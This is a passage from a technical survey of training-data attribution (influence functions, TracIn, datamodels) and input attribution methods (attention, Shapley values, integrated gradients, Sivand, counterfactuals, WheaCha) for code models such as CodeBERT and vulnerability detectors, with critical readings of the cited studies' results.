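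Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, rely on actual retraining but spread its cost over many examples. Researchers train a large number of models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output for a chosen input. They then fit a weighted sum that predicts the output from the list of examples in the subset:

f(S) ≈ b + Σⱼ wⱼ · [1 if example j is in S, otherwise 0]

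The weight wⱼ is the average effect of including example j. This partly solves the problem of duplicates, which mask each other's effects in leave-one-out retraining. If each random subset contains half the data, each of two copies makes a difference whenever the other is absent, so each gets half the credit. The same trained models can be reused for any number of test inputs, but training enough of them is infeasible for a large language model.

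### Finding mislabelled code

A wrongly labelled example should make a model worse on correctly labelled ones, so a strongly negative score may point to a bad label. Dau, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Using Data-Influence Methods to Detect Noisy Samples in Source Code Corpora*, tested this on POJ-104, a set of 52,000 C programs that belong to 104 classes. They changed the labels of 10% of the programs at random and trained two models, CodeBERT and ASTNN, a network that works on abstract syntax trees. For reference they took validation programs that the model classified correctly and with high confidence. They added up each training program's influence on this set and treated the lowest scores as suspicious. The table gives the share of suspicious programs that really had a wrong label:

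| Model | Method | Lowest 1% | Lowest 5% | Lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | Influence function | 94.2% | 84.9% | 59.7% |
| ASTNN | TracIn | 91.1% | 80.0% | 56.0% |
| CodeBERT | Influence function | 64.2% | 31.5% | 14.9% |
| CodeBERT | TracIn | 72.4% | 49.3% | 35.4% |

Picking programs at random would give about 10% in every column. The results for ASTNN are far better than that, but for CodeBERT, influence functions do well only at the very bottom of the ranking. The figures for the lowest 5% and 10% imply that the programs between those two cutoffs had almost no wrong labels, fewer than random picking would find. This suggests that something other than label quality affected their ranking.

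*Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2023), by a group that includes members of Dau's team, traces much of the noise to comparisons between examples with different labels. If only the last layer's parameters are counted, the dot product of two examples' gradients equals the similarity of their output errors multiplied by the similarity of their final hidden states. The error similarity is positive when the examples share a label, because their output errors point the same way. It is usually smaller when the labels differ, and a slight change in the outputs can then flip its sign.

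They work this out for a model that gives probability α to the correct label and divides the rest equally among the other d − 1. The first factor is (1 − α)²·d/(d − 1) for two examples with the same label and −(1 − α)²·d/(d − 1)² for two with different labels. With the 104 classes of POJ-104, the same-label factor is 103 times larger in magnitude. With two classes, as in vulnerability detection, the factors are equal in magnitude, so the noise would have to come from the hidden states.

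Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is to score each training example against each class separately and keep the lowest score, since a mislabelled example should do most harm to the class it truly belongs to. One of their tests used CodeBERT on BigCloneBench, a collection of code pairs labelled by whether both pieces do the same thing. After they changed 20% of the labels, the class-based versions of influence functions and TracIn found the errors more accurately than the originals, as they did on English text. Nguyen and colleagues didn't retrain the model on the cleaned data.

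The wrong labels in both studies were random, and real labelling errors may be harder to find. For example, functions labelled "vulnerable" only because of a security fix elsewhere may resemble one another, so a model can learn them as a pattern. Once the model fits them well, their gradients shrink, which reduces their influence.

Dau and colleagues tested their method on real errors, using Devign. They removed the 1% of functions with the lowest scores and fine-tuned CodeBERT again from scratch. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 63.3% with influence functions and to 63.4% with TracIn. Removing a random 1%, about 220 functions, lowered it to 61.7%. That drop is surprisingly large for so few functions, which makes gains of half a point difficult to trust. They also chose 1% because it gave the best result.

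The choice of reference functions causes another problem when a detector relies on a shortcut. If CodeBERT has learned that `strcpy` means "vulnerable", the functions it classifies correctly will mostly be ones for which that rule works. A training example with a guarded call to `strcpy` and the correct label "safe" would weaken the rule, so it would look harmful. The procedure could then delete the examples that would have corrected the mistake about `set_name`.

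### Choosing code for pre-training

Influence scores can also help developers decide what to train on. Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a code model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from StarCoderData. They then scored new files by direct measurement. They recorded the model's loss on a set of benchmark problems and their solutions, ran a single training step on one file and recorded the loss again:

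score(x) = loss before the step on x − loss after the step on x

A positive score means the step helped. The score describes the immediate effect of training an existing model on a file, whereas an influence function estimates the effect of leaving a file out of the whole training run.

Xing and colleagues scored 20,000 files, 2,000 from each of ten languages. They continued training a model on the highest-scoring half and, separately, on the lowest-scoring half, and repeated the experiment five times. The model trained on the top half generally did better on most of the seven programming tasks. This confirms the scores for large groups of files, but the conditions were favourable. The experiment compared the top half with the bottom half rather than with a random selection, and the problems used to compute the scores came from the same benchmarks that measured the improvement.

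Xing and colleagues found that a file's score depended heavily on when in training they measured it. Scores after 20 billion tokens had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with scores after 100 billion, compared with 0.69 between 80 and 100 billion. Scores also depended on the task. Those for the Python, Java and C++ versions of HumanEval agreed fairly well, with correlations above 0.50. But scores for DS-1000, a set of data science problems in Python, had a correlation of −0.11 with those for HumanEval in Python, and they found no notable agreement among their four Python benchmarks.

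For Python tasks, the scores of Python files varied more than those of other files, though Python files were no more useful on average. On HumanEval in Python, the standard deviation was 0.00104 for Python files and between 0.00041 and 0.00077 for files in the other languages. The most helpful and most harmful files for a task are therefore likely to be in the task's own language.

Xing and colleagues list each language's average score for four of the tasks, and 35 of the 40 averages are negative. This means that a single training step on a typical file made the model slightly worse, even though the model had learned all its abilities from billions of tokens of similar files. Ordinary training averages each step over many files, so a file may help more there than its one-step score suggests.

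Measuring billions of files one step at a time is impractical, so Xing and colleagues also trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to predict the scores. Its predictions had a rank correlation of at most 0.16 with the measured scores, and using 80,000 measured files instead of 20,000 barely helped. A code model trained on files with high predicted scores did no better than one trained on random files.

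### Which documents influence a language model's answers

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied influence functions to two of Cohere's general-purpose models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The questions concerned facts and mathematics, but code in the training data influenced the answers.

Models of this size require much cruder approximations of the Hessian. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and describes the curvature within each layer with much smaller matrices. They included only the feed-forward part of each layer and treated attention as fixed. Ranking the full training data for one question would take about as much compute as pre-training, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens. They also left out the fine-tuning data, although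 the answers came from fine-tuned versions of the models.

Each model was given 40 factual questions and 40 that required a short calculation. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the calculations, they contained the answer twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Documents further down the ranking contained the result of an intermediate step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample.

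The same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same kind. For 16 of 20 questions about the slope of a line through two points, the 100 documents that most influenced the smaller model included one that gave the procedure in code or equations. For the larger model, this was true of all 20 questions. One of these documents was a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of the line. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures they had learned rather than looking up stored answers.

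StackExchange documents were ten times as common near the top of the rankings for calculations as in the training data, and other code sources were about twice as common. But both were similarly overrepresented at the bottom, among the documents that made the answers less likely. Code therefore strongly influenced the answers in both directions, so the counts alone don't show that more code would improve the models' arithmetic.

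The results also show that a document's causal influence can have little to do with whether it contains the answer. If thousands of documents state a fact, a text search would find all of them, but removing one changes almost nothing, and each document's gradient is small once the model predicts the fact well. Conversely, a document about the slope of a different line can have high influence without containing any of the numbers in the question. Some highly ranked documents may be noise, since the top document for one calculation had nothing to do with the question.

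Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the training documents, so they cannot rule out that the models relied on rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, partly because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant.

### How well the estimates match retraining

Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported in 2021 that influence estimates get worse as networks become more complex. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Basu's group attributed this to the many minima of a deep network's loss and to errors in approximating the Hessian. Estimates for large models therefore need to be checked against retraining, but few have been.

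Ruis and colleagues carried out such a check on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading comprehension test, then removed 2,000 examples and fine-tuned it again, five times for each method of choosing them. Accuracy was 57% after removing a random 2,000 and 38% after removing those with the highest influence according to EK-FAC. A simpler version of TracIn, which used only the final checkpoint, reduced it to 43%, so plain gradients alone produced 14 points of the 19-point drop and using the Hessian added the other 5. On RACE, a multiple-choice test, the differences were smaller. Removing 2,500 of 10,000 examples gave an accuracy of 81% with random removal, 79% with TracIn and 74% with EK-FAC.

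These experiments support the ranking of groups of fine-tuning examples. Ruis and colleagues did not repeat them for pre-training because of the compute required, so retraining has not directly confirmed their findings about code and procedures. The studies on code that did retrain models also tested groups, and none compared a single example's score with the effect of leaving that example out.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, made the comparison for single examples in other settings. They studied SGD-influence, a method related to TracIn that also tracks how later training steps amplify or cancel an example's earlier effect. To measure the true effect, they left one example out of one training step, completed the training and recorded the change in loss.

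They found that the largest correctable error came from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. SGD-influence and TracIn both assume plain gradient descent, in which each step follows the current gradient. Most modern models use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, so an example continues to affect later steps through these averages. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both with the measured effects. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match:

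| Model | Highest learning rate: original | Highest learning rate: AdamW version | Lowest learning rate: original | Lowest learning rate: AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

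Matching the formula to the optimiser improved the estimates in every case, but the learning rate mattered just as much. The formula uses a straight-line approximation for each step, which is less accurate for larger steps. These errors also accumulate, so estimates were less accurate for examples seen early in training than for those seen near the end. Both findings suggest that it will be hard to trace an output to pre-training data, where hundreds of thousands of steps may follow an example. They also affect the work on mislabelled code, because Nguyen and colleagues trained their models with AdamW but used the standard TracIn formula.

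The one-step scores of Xing and colleagues avoid this kind of error because they measure the change in loss directly. But they don't measure what happens to that change later in training.

### Whether different methods agree

When retraining takes too much compute, agreement between methods might still give some reassurance. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods based on gradients, the model's hidden states or attention, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, including one of coding problems, and used every method to score 1,000 training documents for each model and dataset.

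Methods of different types agreed poorly, and the correlation between gradients and text embeddings was negligible. This pattern varied little between models. Since Schoenegger and Roth had no retraining results to compare with, they could not tell which methods were closer to the true effects.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Gradient methods with and without the Hessian did well on this test, even though the correlation between their full rankings was negligible on average. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement about the relative importance of documents that the overall correlation does not capture.

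The arithmetic of the test suggests, less reassuringly, that the two methods' rankings roughly agree for some test examples and are roughly reversed for others. Each test example had its own predictor, which could either follow the first method's order or reverse it. If the predictor is right about 75% of pairs, the two rankings must have a correlation (Kendall's τ) of about +0.5 or −0.5. For the average to be near zero, the sign must vary across test examples. A developer who used the gradient method instead of the Hessian-based one to save compute would then sometimes get the order roughly backwards, with no way of knowing when.

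For code, computing influence only for documents shortlisted by shared words could miss the ones that influence functions would rank highest. In the coding dataset, documents that were neighbours under several methods often shared a prompting style or a way of breaking down the problem. The word-matching method BM25 frequently produced misleading matches because of instructions and templates that recur throughout the data.

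## Measuring which parts of an input program matter

Input attribution is easier to check than training data attribution because checking it doesn't require retraining the model. The main difficulties are choosing a replacement for each removed token and dividing credit among parts of a program that work together.

### Attention weights

A Transformer computes attention weights in the course of its normal work, so they cost almost nothing to obtain. At each layer, the network turns every token's hidden state into three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The attention weight from token i to token j is

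αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where q is a query, k is a key and d is the length of these vectors. The weights for token i add up to 1. The network multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds the results to get the new vector for token i. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. An attention-based explanation combines the weights from one or more heads into a score for each token or line.

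Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, tested whether these weights follow a program's grammar. They used CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also learns from data flow. Among pairs of non-adjacent tokens with a weight above a chosen threshold, they calculated the share that had the same parent in the AST. They also measured how much each head's weights varied between programs, because a head that always points to the previous token follows position rather than content.

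Wan and colleagues report that attention aligns strongly with syntax. In the condition `if exit_code is not None`, for example, one head in CodeBERT's fifth layer closely connected `if`, `exit_code`, `not` and `None`. Attention weights are evidence about how information moves through the network, but they don't identify the tokens that determined an output. A token with a high weight can contribute little because its value vector is very small, or later layers can cancel its contribution. Since hidden states mix information from several tokens, a high weight on `strcpy` may partly reflect information from a length check elsewhere in the code.

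LineVul, a vulnerability detector based on CodeBERT, uses attention to rank suspicious lines. In *UNTRUSTVUL*, Tung, Du and colleagues (2025) describe a function that LineVul correctly flagged with a probability of nearly 100%. The flaw was in a line that opened a file without checking its path, but that line received only 8% of the attention score. Two lines in a different branch received 27% and 18%, and the function's signature received 13%. Tung and colleagues treat this as a sign that LineVul relied on the wrong code. It may have, but attention may also not accurately reflect what LineVul relied on, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the scores alone. Across four detectors, they found almost no relation between a detector's confidence and the overlap of its highlighted lines with the vulnerable ones (rank correlations from −0.19 to 0.11).

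### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Suppose a detector outputs 0.1 for a program without statements a and b, 0.4 with only a, 0.2 with only b, and 0.9 with both. Removing a from the full program lowers the output by 0.7, and removing b lowers it by 0.5. These scores add up to 1.2, but the two statements together raise the output by only 0.8. The sum is higher because it counts the statements' joint effect twice, once in each score.

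Shapley values avoid this by adding the statements in every possible order:

| Order | Credit for a | Credit for b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| b, then a | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The averages add up to 0.8, as they should. For n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

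where S runs over every set of parts that excludes i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i, and the second is what i adds to them.

An average can hide how the parts work together. A second detector with outputs of 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 would also give a a score of 0.5 and b a score of 0.3. In this detector, however, each statement adds a fixed amount whether or not the other is present. Deleting a would lower the first detector's output to 0.2 but the second's only to 0.4.

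The number of versions to run doubles with each additional part, so a function with 20 statements has more than a million. SHAP runs a sample of them and estimates the Shapley values by regression. FeatureSHAP, in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, also reduces the number by scoring larger units.

Integrated gradients uses slopes instead of trying combinations. A single gradient at the real input can mislead, because the output may already be so close to its maximum that a small change to an essential token has no effect. The method therefore averages the gradients on a straight path from a baseline input x′, meant to contain no information, to the real input x:

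IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + u(x − x′))/∂xᵢ du

In a code model, each xᵢ is one number in a token's vector, and the token's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. The token scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, an average over a few dozen points approximates the integral.

In the example of the two statements, let s and t run from 0 to 1 as a and b go from absent to present. The function f(s, t) = 0.1 + 0.3s + 0.1t + 0.4st matches all four outputs of the first detector. If s and t rise together from 0 to 1, the slope for a rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and averages 0.5, while the slope for b rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and averages 0.3. These averages equal the Shapley values. A real network's output can vary in much more complicated ways between the four points, so the two methods usually give different scores.

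The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline contains b, the output rises from 0.2 to 0.9 along the path, so a scores 0.7 and b scores zero. For code, the baseline could be a sequence of zero vectors, padding tokens or the mask tokens used in pre-training. None of these is neutral. If a detector gives a sequence of padding tokens a probability of 0.6 and `set_name` a probability of 0.9, the scores account for only the difference of 0.3.

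### Shrinking a program with Sivand

Sivand deletes code until only what the prediction needs is left. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification*, based it on delta debugging, a technique that programmers use to reduce a crashing input to a small one that still causes the crash. Sivand works in the same way, but the condition it preserves is the model's prediction:

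1. Split the program into n pieces, starting with two.
2. Run the model on each piece alone. If one gives the original prediction, keep only that piece and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, remove each piece in turn and run the model on the rest. If the prediction survives, continue with the shorter program.
4. If neither works, double the number of pieces, up to one per token or character.

The search stops when removing any single remaining part would change the prediction. The result may not be the shortest program that keeps the prediction, since removing two parts together might still preserve it.

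Rabin and colleagues applied Sivand to four neural models. Two of them, code2vec and code2seq, predicted the names of Java methods. The other two, a recurrent network and a Transformer, were used to detect where Python code contained the wrong variable. Sivand could often remove 90% or more of a program without changing the model's prediction.

In one example, code2vec correctly named an Android method `onCreate`, which called its parent class's `onCreate` and then set up the screen. Sivand reduced the method to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, where the first `onCreate` is the name to predict and the second is the only real clue left. The model still gave the right name a score of 0.79. A programmer might have inferred the name from the call to the parent class or from familiarity with Android, but code2vec needed neither. Rabin and colleagues also found that code2vec's attention scores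 corresponded poorly to the tokens needed for its predictions.

The reduced program shows that one clue was enough for the prediction, but not that the model used only that clue in the original program. If either of two clues in a function is enough, Sivand will delete one, and which one depends on the search order. WheaCha, another method made for code, also looks for a small fragment responsible for a prediction.

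Sivand's running time can grow with the square of the program's length. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022), which proposes a rival method, gives Sivand's running time as hundreds of hours for 10,000 functions, or more than a minute each, and its own method's as two minutes in total.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the program that would have changed the model's output. Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, set three conditions for one:

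- The model gives different outputs for the original program and the changed one.
- The correct answers for the two programs also differ.
- The changed program is natural, meaning that it could have come from the same distribution as the original.

The second condition distinguishes a counterfactual from an adversarial example, which is a change that makes the model give a wrong answer while the correct answer stays the same, and the third excludes broken code.

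To find such changes, they hide a token and have a masked language model, trained to fill gaps in code, suggest replacements. They then run the model under study on each altered program. If no replacement changes the output, they add another token to the most promising candidate and try again. When a name occurs several times, they replace every occurrence.

They tested the method at Facebook on models that review code changes. In one example, a model predicts that a change will slow a program down. The counterfactual replaces a new call to `genHandle` with `genSimple`, and the model no longer predicts a slowdown. The programmer learns which call to look at and what kind of alternative would change the prediction.

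No algorithm can check the second condition without knowing the correct answers. Cito and colleagues argue that an accurate model makes this check mostly unnecessary, because when the model's output changes, the correct answer will usually have changed too. They also use cases where the condition fails to identify doubtful warnings. If replacing `strcpy` in `set_name` with another copying function removes the warning, a programmer can see that the function was safe both before and after. The programmer then has good reason to distrust the warning, because the replacement repaired nothing.

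Three engineers and researchers at Facebook judged 30 predictions with these explanations. They found 25 of the explanations useful and correctly identified 26 of the predictions as right or wrong. The study did not have them judge predictions without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped.

Cito and colleagues also compared their method with SEDC, which deletes tokens until the output changes. For 11 code changes with reasons written by experts, they preferred explanations that matched those reasons and, among these, the shorter one. Their method won or tied in 10 cases and SEDC in two. SEDC found no explanation in four. However, they started with 30 changes and dropped those for which their own method found no counterfactual of at most five tokens, so the comparison left out the cases where it did worst. Agreement with experts also measures how plausible an explanation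 is, and a model can be right for reasons that no expert would give.

### Tests of explainers on vulnerability detectors

A common way to test an explainer, the tool that produces the scores, is to remove the tokens it ranks highest and see how far the output falls. For a set of selected tokens r, two standard measures are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

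A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the selected tokens makes the model much less confident in its output, and low sufficiency, because those tokens alone nearly reproduce the output. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, adds that negative comprehensiveness is an especially bad sign, because it means the model became more confident without the supposedly important tokens. In the example with two statements, choosing *a* gives a comprehensiveness of 0.7 and a sufficiency of 0.5.

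Some studies calculate these measures differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the predicted label changes and ignores the size of the change in probability. If the detector warns above 0.5, removing either a or b cancels the warning, so both get the same comprehensiveness under this method. Scores with the same name may therefore not be comparable across studies.

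In an early large comparison of detectors, *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022) reproduced 11 deep models, compared nine on common datasets and explained seven. They used GNNExplainer, which looks for the important edges in a graph, for two of the seven and the toolkit LIT for the rest. For each function, they added up the token scores in every line, took the ten highest-scoring lines and measured how much these lines overlapped between models, but they did not measure fidelity.

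Pairs of models shared between 3.38 and 6.88 of these ten lines on average. Steenhoek and colleagues consider this notable because all nine models agreed on only 7% of the test functions. However, the overlap means little without a chance level for comparison, because many functions are short. In a function of 15 lines, two random choices of ten would share 6.7 lines on average.

LineVul correctly flagged a function that allocated memory and never released it, but the line with the allocation was not among the ten highest-ranked lines. Lines containing the word `error` appeared in the top ten 2.79 times as often as their frequency in the code would predict.

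In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured the fidelity of ten explainers across seven detectors. Five explainers worked on detectors that read code as a graph, and five on detectors that read it as a sequence. For sequences, fidelity was the average fall in the predicted probability after altering the 1, 3, 5 or 7 highest-scoring tokens. For graphs, they either masked the highest-scoring parts or kept only those parts and masked everything else. Keeping only the highest-scoring parts was uninformative on real code, where even random selections scored well.

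They also measured line coverage, the share of the tokens or graph parts in known vulnerable lines that an explainer selected. One version used the lines that trigger the flaw, and another used the lines the repair changed. The table gives results for the detector SySeVR with seven selected tokens. SARD is a collection of test programs with known weaknesses.

| Explainer | Fidelity, SARD | Fidelity, BigVul | Coverage of repaired lines, SARD |
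|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Gradient × input | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| DeepLift | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Random selection | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Highest possible coverage | – | – | 0.86 |

LRP and DeepLift pass the output score back through the network's layers to the input, and gradient × input multiplies each input value by its gradient. LIME had by far the highest fidelity. DeepLift had the lowest, but it covered slightly more of the repaired lines than LIME did. All five methods beat random selection by a wide margin on fidelity but only slightly on coverage.

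Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors. That is right if the purpose is to find the flaw. But if the purpose is to describe the detector, a faithful explanation may rightly have low coverage, because the detector may not be using the flaw. Another of their experiments supports this reading. They repaired vulnerable functions by hand in ways that the training data did not contain, and the detectors recognised only 10% to 32% of the repaired functions as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points below their accuracy on the dataset's own repairs.

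They also made 100 random changes to each correctly flagged function and examined those that cancelled the warning. Depending on the detector, 43% to 90% of these changes touched neither the lines that trigger the flaw nor the lines that the repair changed. Most of a function usually lies outside those lines, so most random changes would miss them anyway, which makes these figures weaker evidence against the detectors than they appear.

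The most recent comparison is *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?* (Roy, Roy and Roy, 2026), which introduces CoScoreX, a method that scores tokens by combining information from similar code and from examples of the opposite class. Roy and colleagues compared it with six established explainers on four Transformers trained for software engineering tasks, and measured fidelity by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They describe CoScoreX as competitive and stable, and report that it does best at finding small sets of sufficient tokens. They list both measures' reliance on masking as a limitation.

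### Why explainers disagree

Cheng and colleagues give two examples of disagreement between explainers, using functions from the network tools tcpdump and curl. The detector Reveal correctly flagged both functions, but five explainers highlighted different code in each, and none selected the line that the developers later repaired.

Explainers can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a detector's output starts at 0.1, rises by 0.6 if either of two dangerous calls is present, and rises by 0.1 if the function has a certain name. When all three features are present, deleting one call changes nothing because the other remains, so deletion scores each call 0 and the name 0.1. The Shapley values are 0.3 for each call and 0.1 for the name, which puts the calls above the name. Deletion measures the effect of a single edit, while Shapley values divide the total increase among all three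 features. A programmer choosing one edit needs deletion scores, but Shapley values are more useful to someone studying what the detector learned.

Fidelity tests cannot settle all such disagreements, because they favour methods that resemble the test. For example, an explainer that looks for tokens whose removal lowers the model's output will tend to score well on a test that measures that same drop.

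### Programs unlike the training data

All methods that delete code can also produce unnatural programs. No developer writes `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, so training would not have prepared code2vec for it. Cito and colleagues argue that when unnatural code changes a model's output, the change may show only that the model is fragile. In one of their examples, replacing a return value with the meaningless `await 5` could remove a performance warning and so draw attention to a harmless line.

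Rabin and colleagues take the success of such reductions as evidence that a model depends very little on the function as a whole, since it gives the same answer for a nearly unreadable fragment. The argument is persuasive for method naming, because a model with a large vocabulary of names is unlikely to produce `onCreate` by accident. It is less persuasive for a detector with two possible outputs, because a detector that tends to flag anything unfamiliar will keep its warning for almost any fragment of `set_name`.

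Even in the `onCreate` example, the score did not fall steadily as the clues disappeared. It dropped from 0.98 to 0.46 over several deletions, then rose to 0.86 after more. The later deletions can hardly have added evidence for the name, so the score must also have depended on how irregular the code looked.

Natural replacements are one way to reduce the problem, but they also limit the test, because a language model asked to replace `strcpy` may suggest another copying function that the detector treats the same way.

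A more thorough approach is to retrain the model on the altered inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) introduced this test as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". An explainer ranks the features of every example in the training and test sets. Researchers replace the highest-ranked share, such as 30%, with a constant value, train a new model on the altered data and measure its accuracy. Because the new model is trained with these replacements, the altered test inputs resemble its training data. If accuracy falls sharply, the explainer found features that carried useful information.

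Most published results are for images. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With pixels ranked by integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did badly, even though it satisfies completeness, so a method can divide the output exactly among the inputs and still rank them poorly. The baseline may contribute to this, since *GANMEX* (2020) obtained better ROAR results with realistic images of another class as the baseline than with zeros.

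ROAR requires retraining many models, which would take a great deal of compute for a large code model. The pruning study trained 120, three for each combination of eight methods and five levels of removal. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is also biased in favour of blurry explanations. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, for example, smoothing one method's scores improved its results.

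*GANMEX* raises a more basic objection. ROAR evaluates a series of new models, so its results reflect the dataset more than the model that needed explaining. Suppose an explainer correctly reports that the detector flagged `set_name` because of `strcpy`. Researchers remove `strcpy` from all the data and retrain, and the new detector learns to use `strlen`, which often appears in the same functions. Accuracy stays the same, so the correct explanation fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed.

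Vulnerability detectors would be difficult for this reason and because they vary between training runs. Steenhoek and colleagues trained each of their nine models three times with different random seeds, and on average 34.9% of the test functions had labels that changed between runs. A retrained detector may therefore rely on different tokens even if nobody has removed anything.

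## Tracing a prediction to a code fragment and then to training programs

The fragment that Sivand leaves behind is enough to produce the model's prediction, but deleting it from the original program might not change that prediction. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) looks for fragments that are enough to produce the prediction and whose deletion changes it. It then searches the training data for programs with similar fragments and presents those programs as the origin of the prediction. Early versions of the paper covered only models that predict method names. A July 2022 revision added CodeBERT and GGNN, a graph network for C# programs.

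### What counts as wheat

WheaCha divides a program into "wheat", the features responsible for a prediction, and "chaff", which is everything else. For a model M and a program P, the wheat W is a set of statements or expressions that meets four conditions:

- It is part of P, so its tokens all occur in P in the same order.
- It is sufficient: M(W) = M(P).
- It is necessary: M(P without W) ≠ M(P).
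- It is minimal: no shorter fragment meets the other three conditions.

An early version of the paper applies this definition to a Java method that code2seq correctly names `addItem`. The method calls `super.initQueue()` and stops if the given position is beyond the end of the list `mItems`. Otherwise, it inserts an item with `mItems.add(position, dummyItem)` and sends a notice of the change. In debug mode, it records a message with `log("Add item;")`.

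If the body contains only `log("Add item;")`, code2seq still predicts `addItem`, so the log message is sufficient for the prediction. It isn't necessary, because deleting it from the full method doesn't change the prediction. The expression `mItems.add(dummyItem)` is both sufficient and necessary. Code2seq predicts `addItem` from that expression alone, and predicts `initQueue` if it is deleted from the full method. The log message is still present in that case, but the call to `super.initQueue()` outweighs it.

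The necessity condition also means that when either of two clues is enough for the prediction, the wheat has to include both, while Sivand keeps only one. Removing just one of them from the program would leave the prediction unchanged.

A minimal fragment always exists, because the whole body meets the first three conditions and the search can only shorten it. But two fragments of the same length can both qualify, so the fragment found may be only one of several reasons for the prediction.

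### Reduce and Mutate

A method with n tokens has 2ⁿ possible fragments, too many to test, so HuoYan, the tool that implements WheaCha, searches in two steps. The first step, Reduce, looks for the smallest set of whole statements that is sufficient and necessary, starting with single statements and moving on to pairs and triples. In the first version of the paper, three statements were always enough, and one was enough for about 83% of methods. With a maximum of three, a method with 20 statements has at most 1,350 sets to test instead of about a million.

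Mutate then works through the syntax tree of those statements. It tries to delete each node or replace its value with an unknown word, and keeps the change if the fragment still passes both tests. Replacement is useful because a model may respond to the form of an expression, such as a field access, regardless of the field's name.

In the example, Reduce selects the statement that adds the item, and Mutate removes `position` from it. The 2022 revision uses a slightly different `addItem` and another model, seq-GNN, which combines a recurrent network with a graph network. In that version, Mutate can remove both arguments, leaving `mItems.add()`.

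Delta debugging, the search that Sivand uses, does worse on the same method. It reduces 19 tokens to ten and then to five, and gets no further:

| Tokens kept | Sufficient and necessary? |
|---|---|
| `size`, `return`, `mItems`, `add`, `position` | Yes |
| `return`, `mItems`, `add`, `position` | No |
| `mItems`, `add` | Yes |

From the five tokens, delta debugging tries each half, each single token, and each set of four. All of these fail, the halves because they separate `mItems` from `add`, so the search never tests the pair that works. It relies on predictions being monotonic, meaning that adding tokens to a passing fragment should give another passing fragment. Here the pair passes, a set of four containing it fails, and the full five pass.

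Wang and colleagues ran both searches on four models. HuoYan found a smaller fragment than delta debugging for over 91% of the test programs and the same fragment for the rest. It took less than 20 seconds per program on average.

| Model | Dataset | Tokens, delta debugging | Tokens, HuoYan | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Java-small | 14.2 | 8.5 | 59.3% | 40.7% | – |
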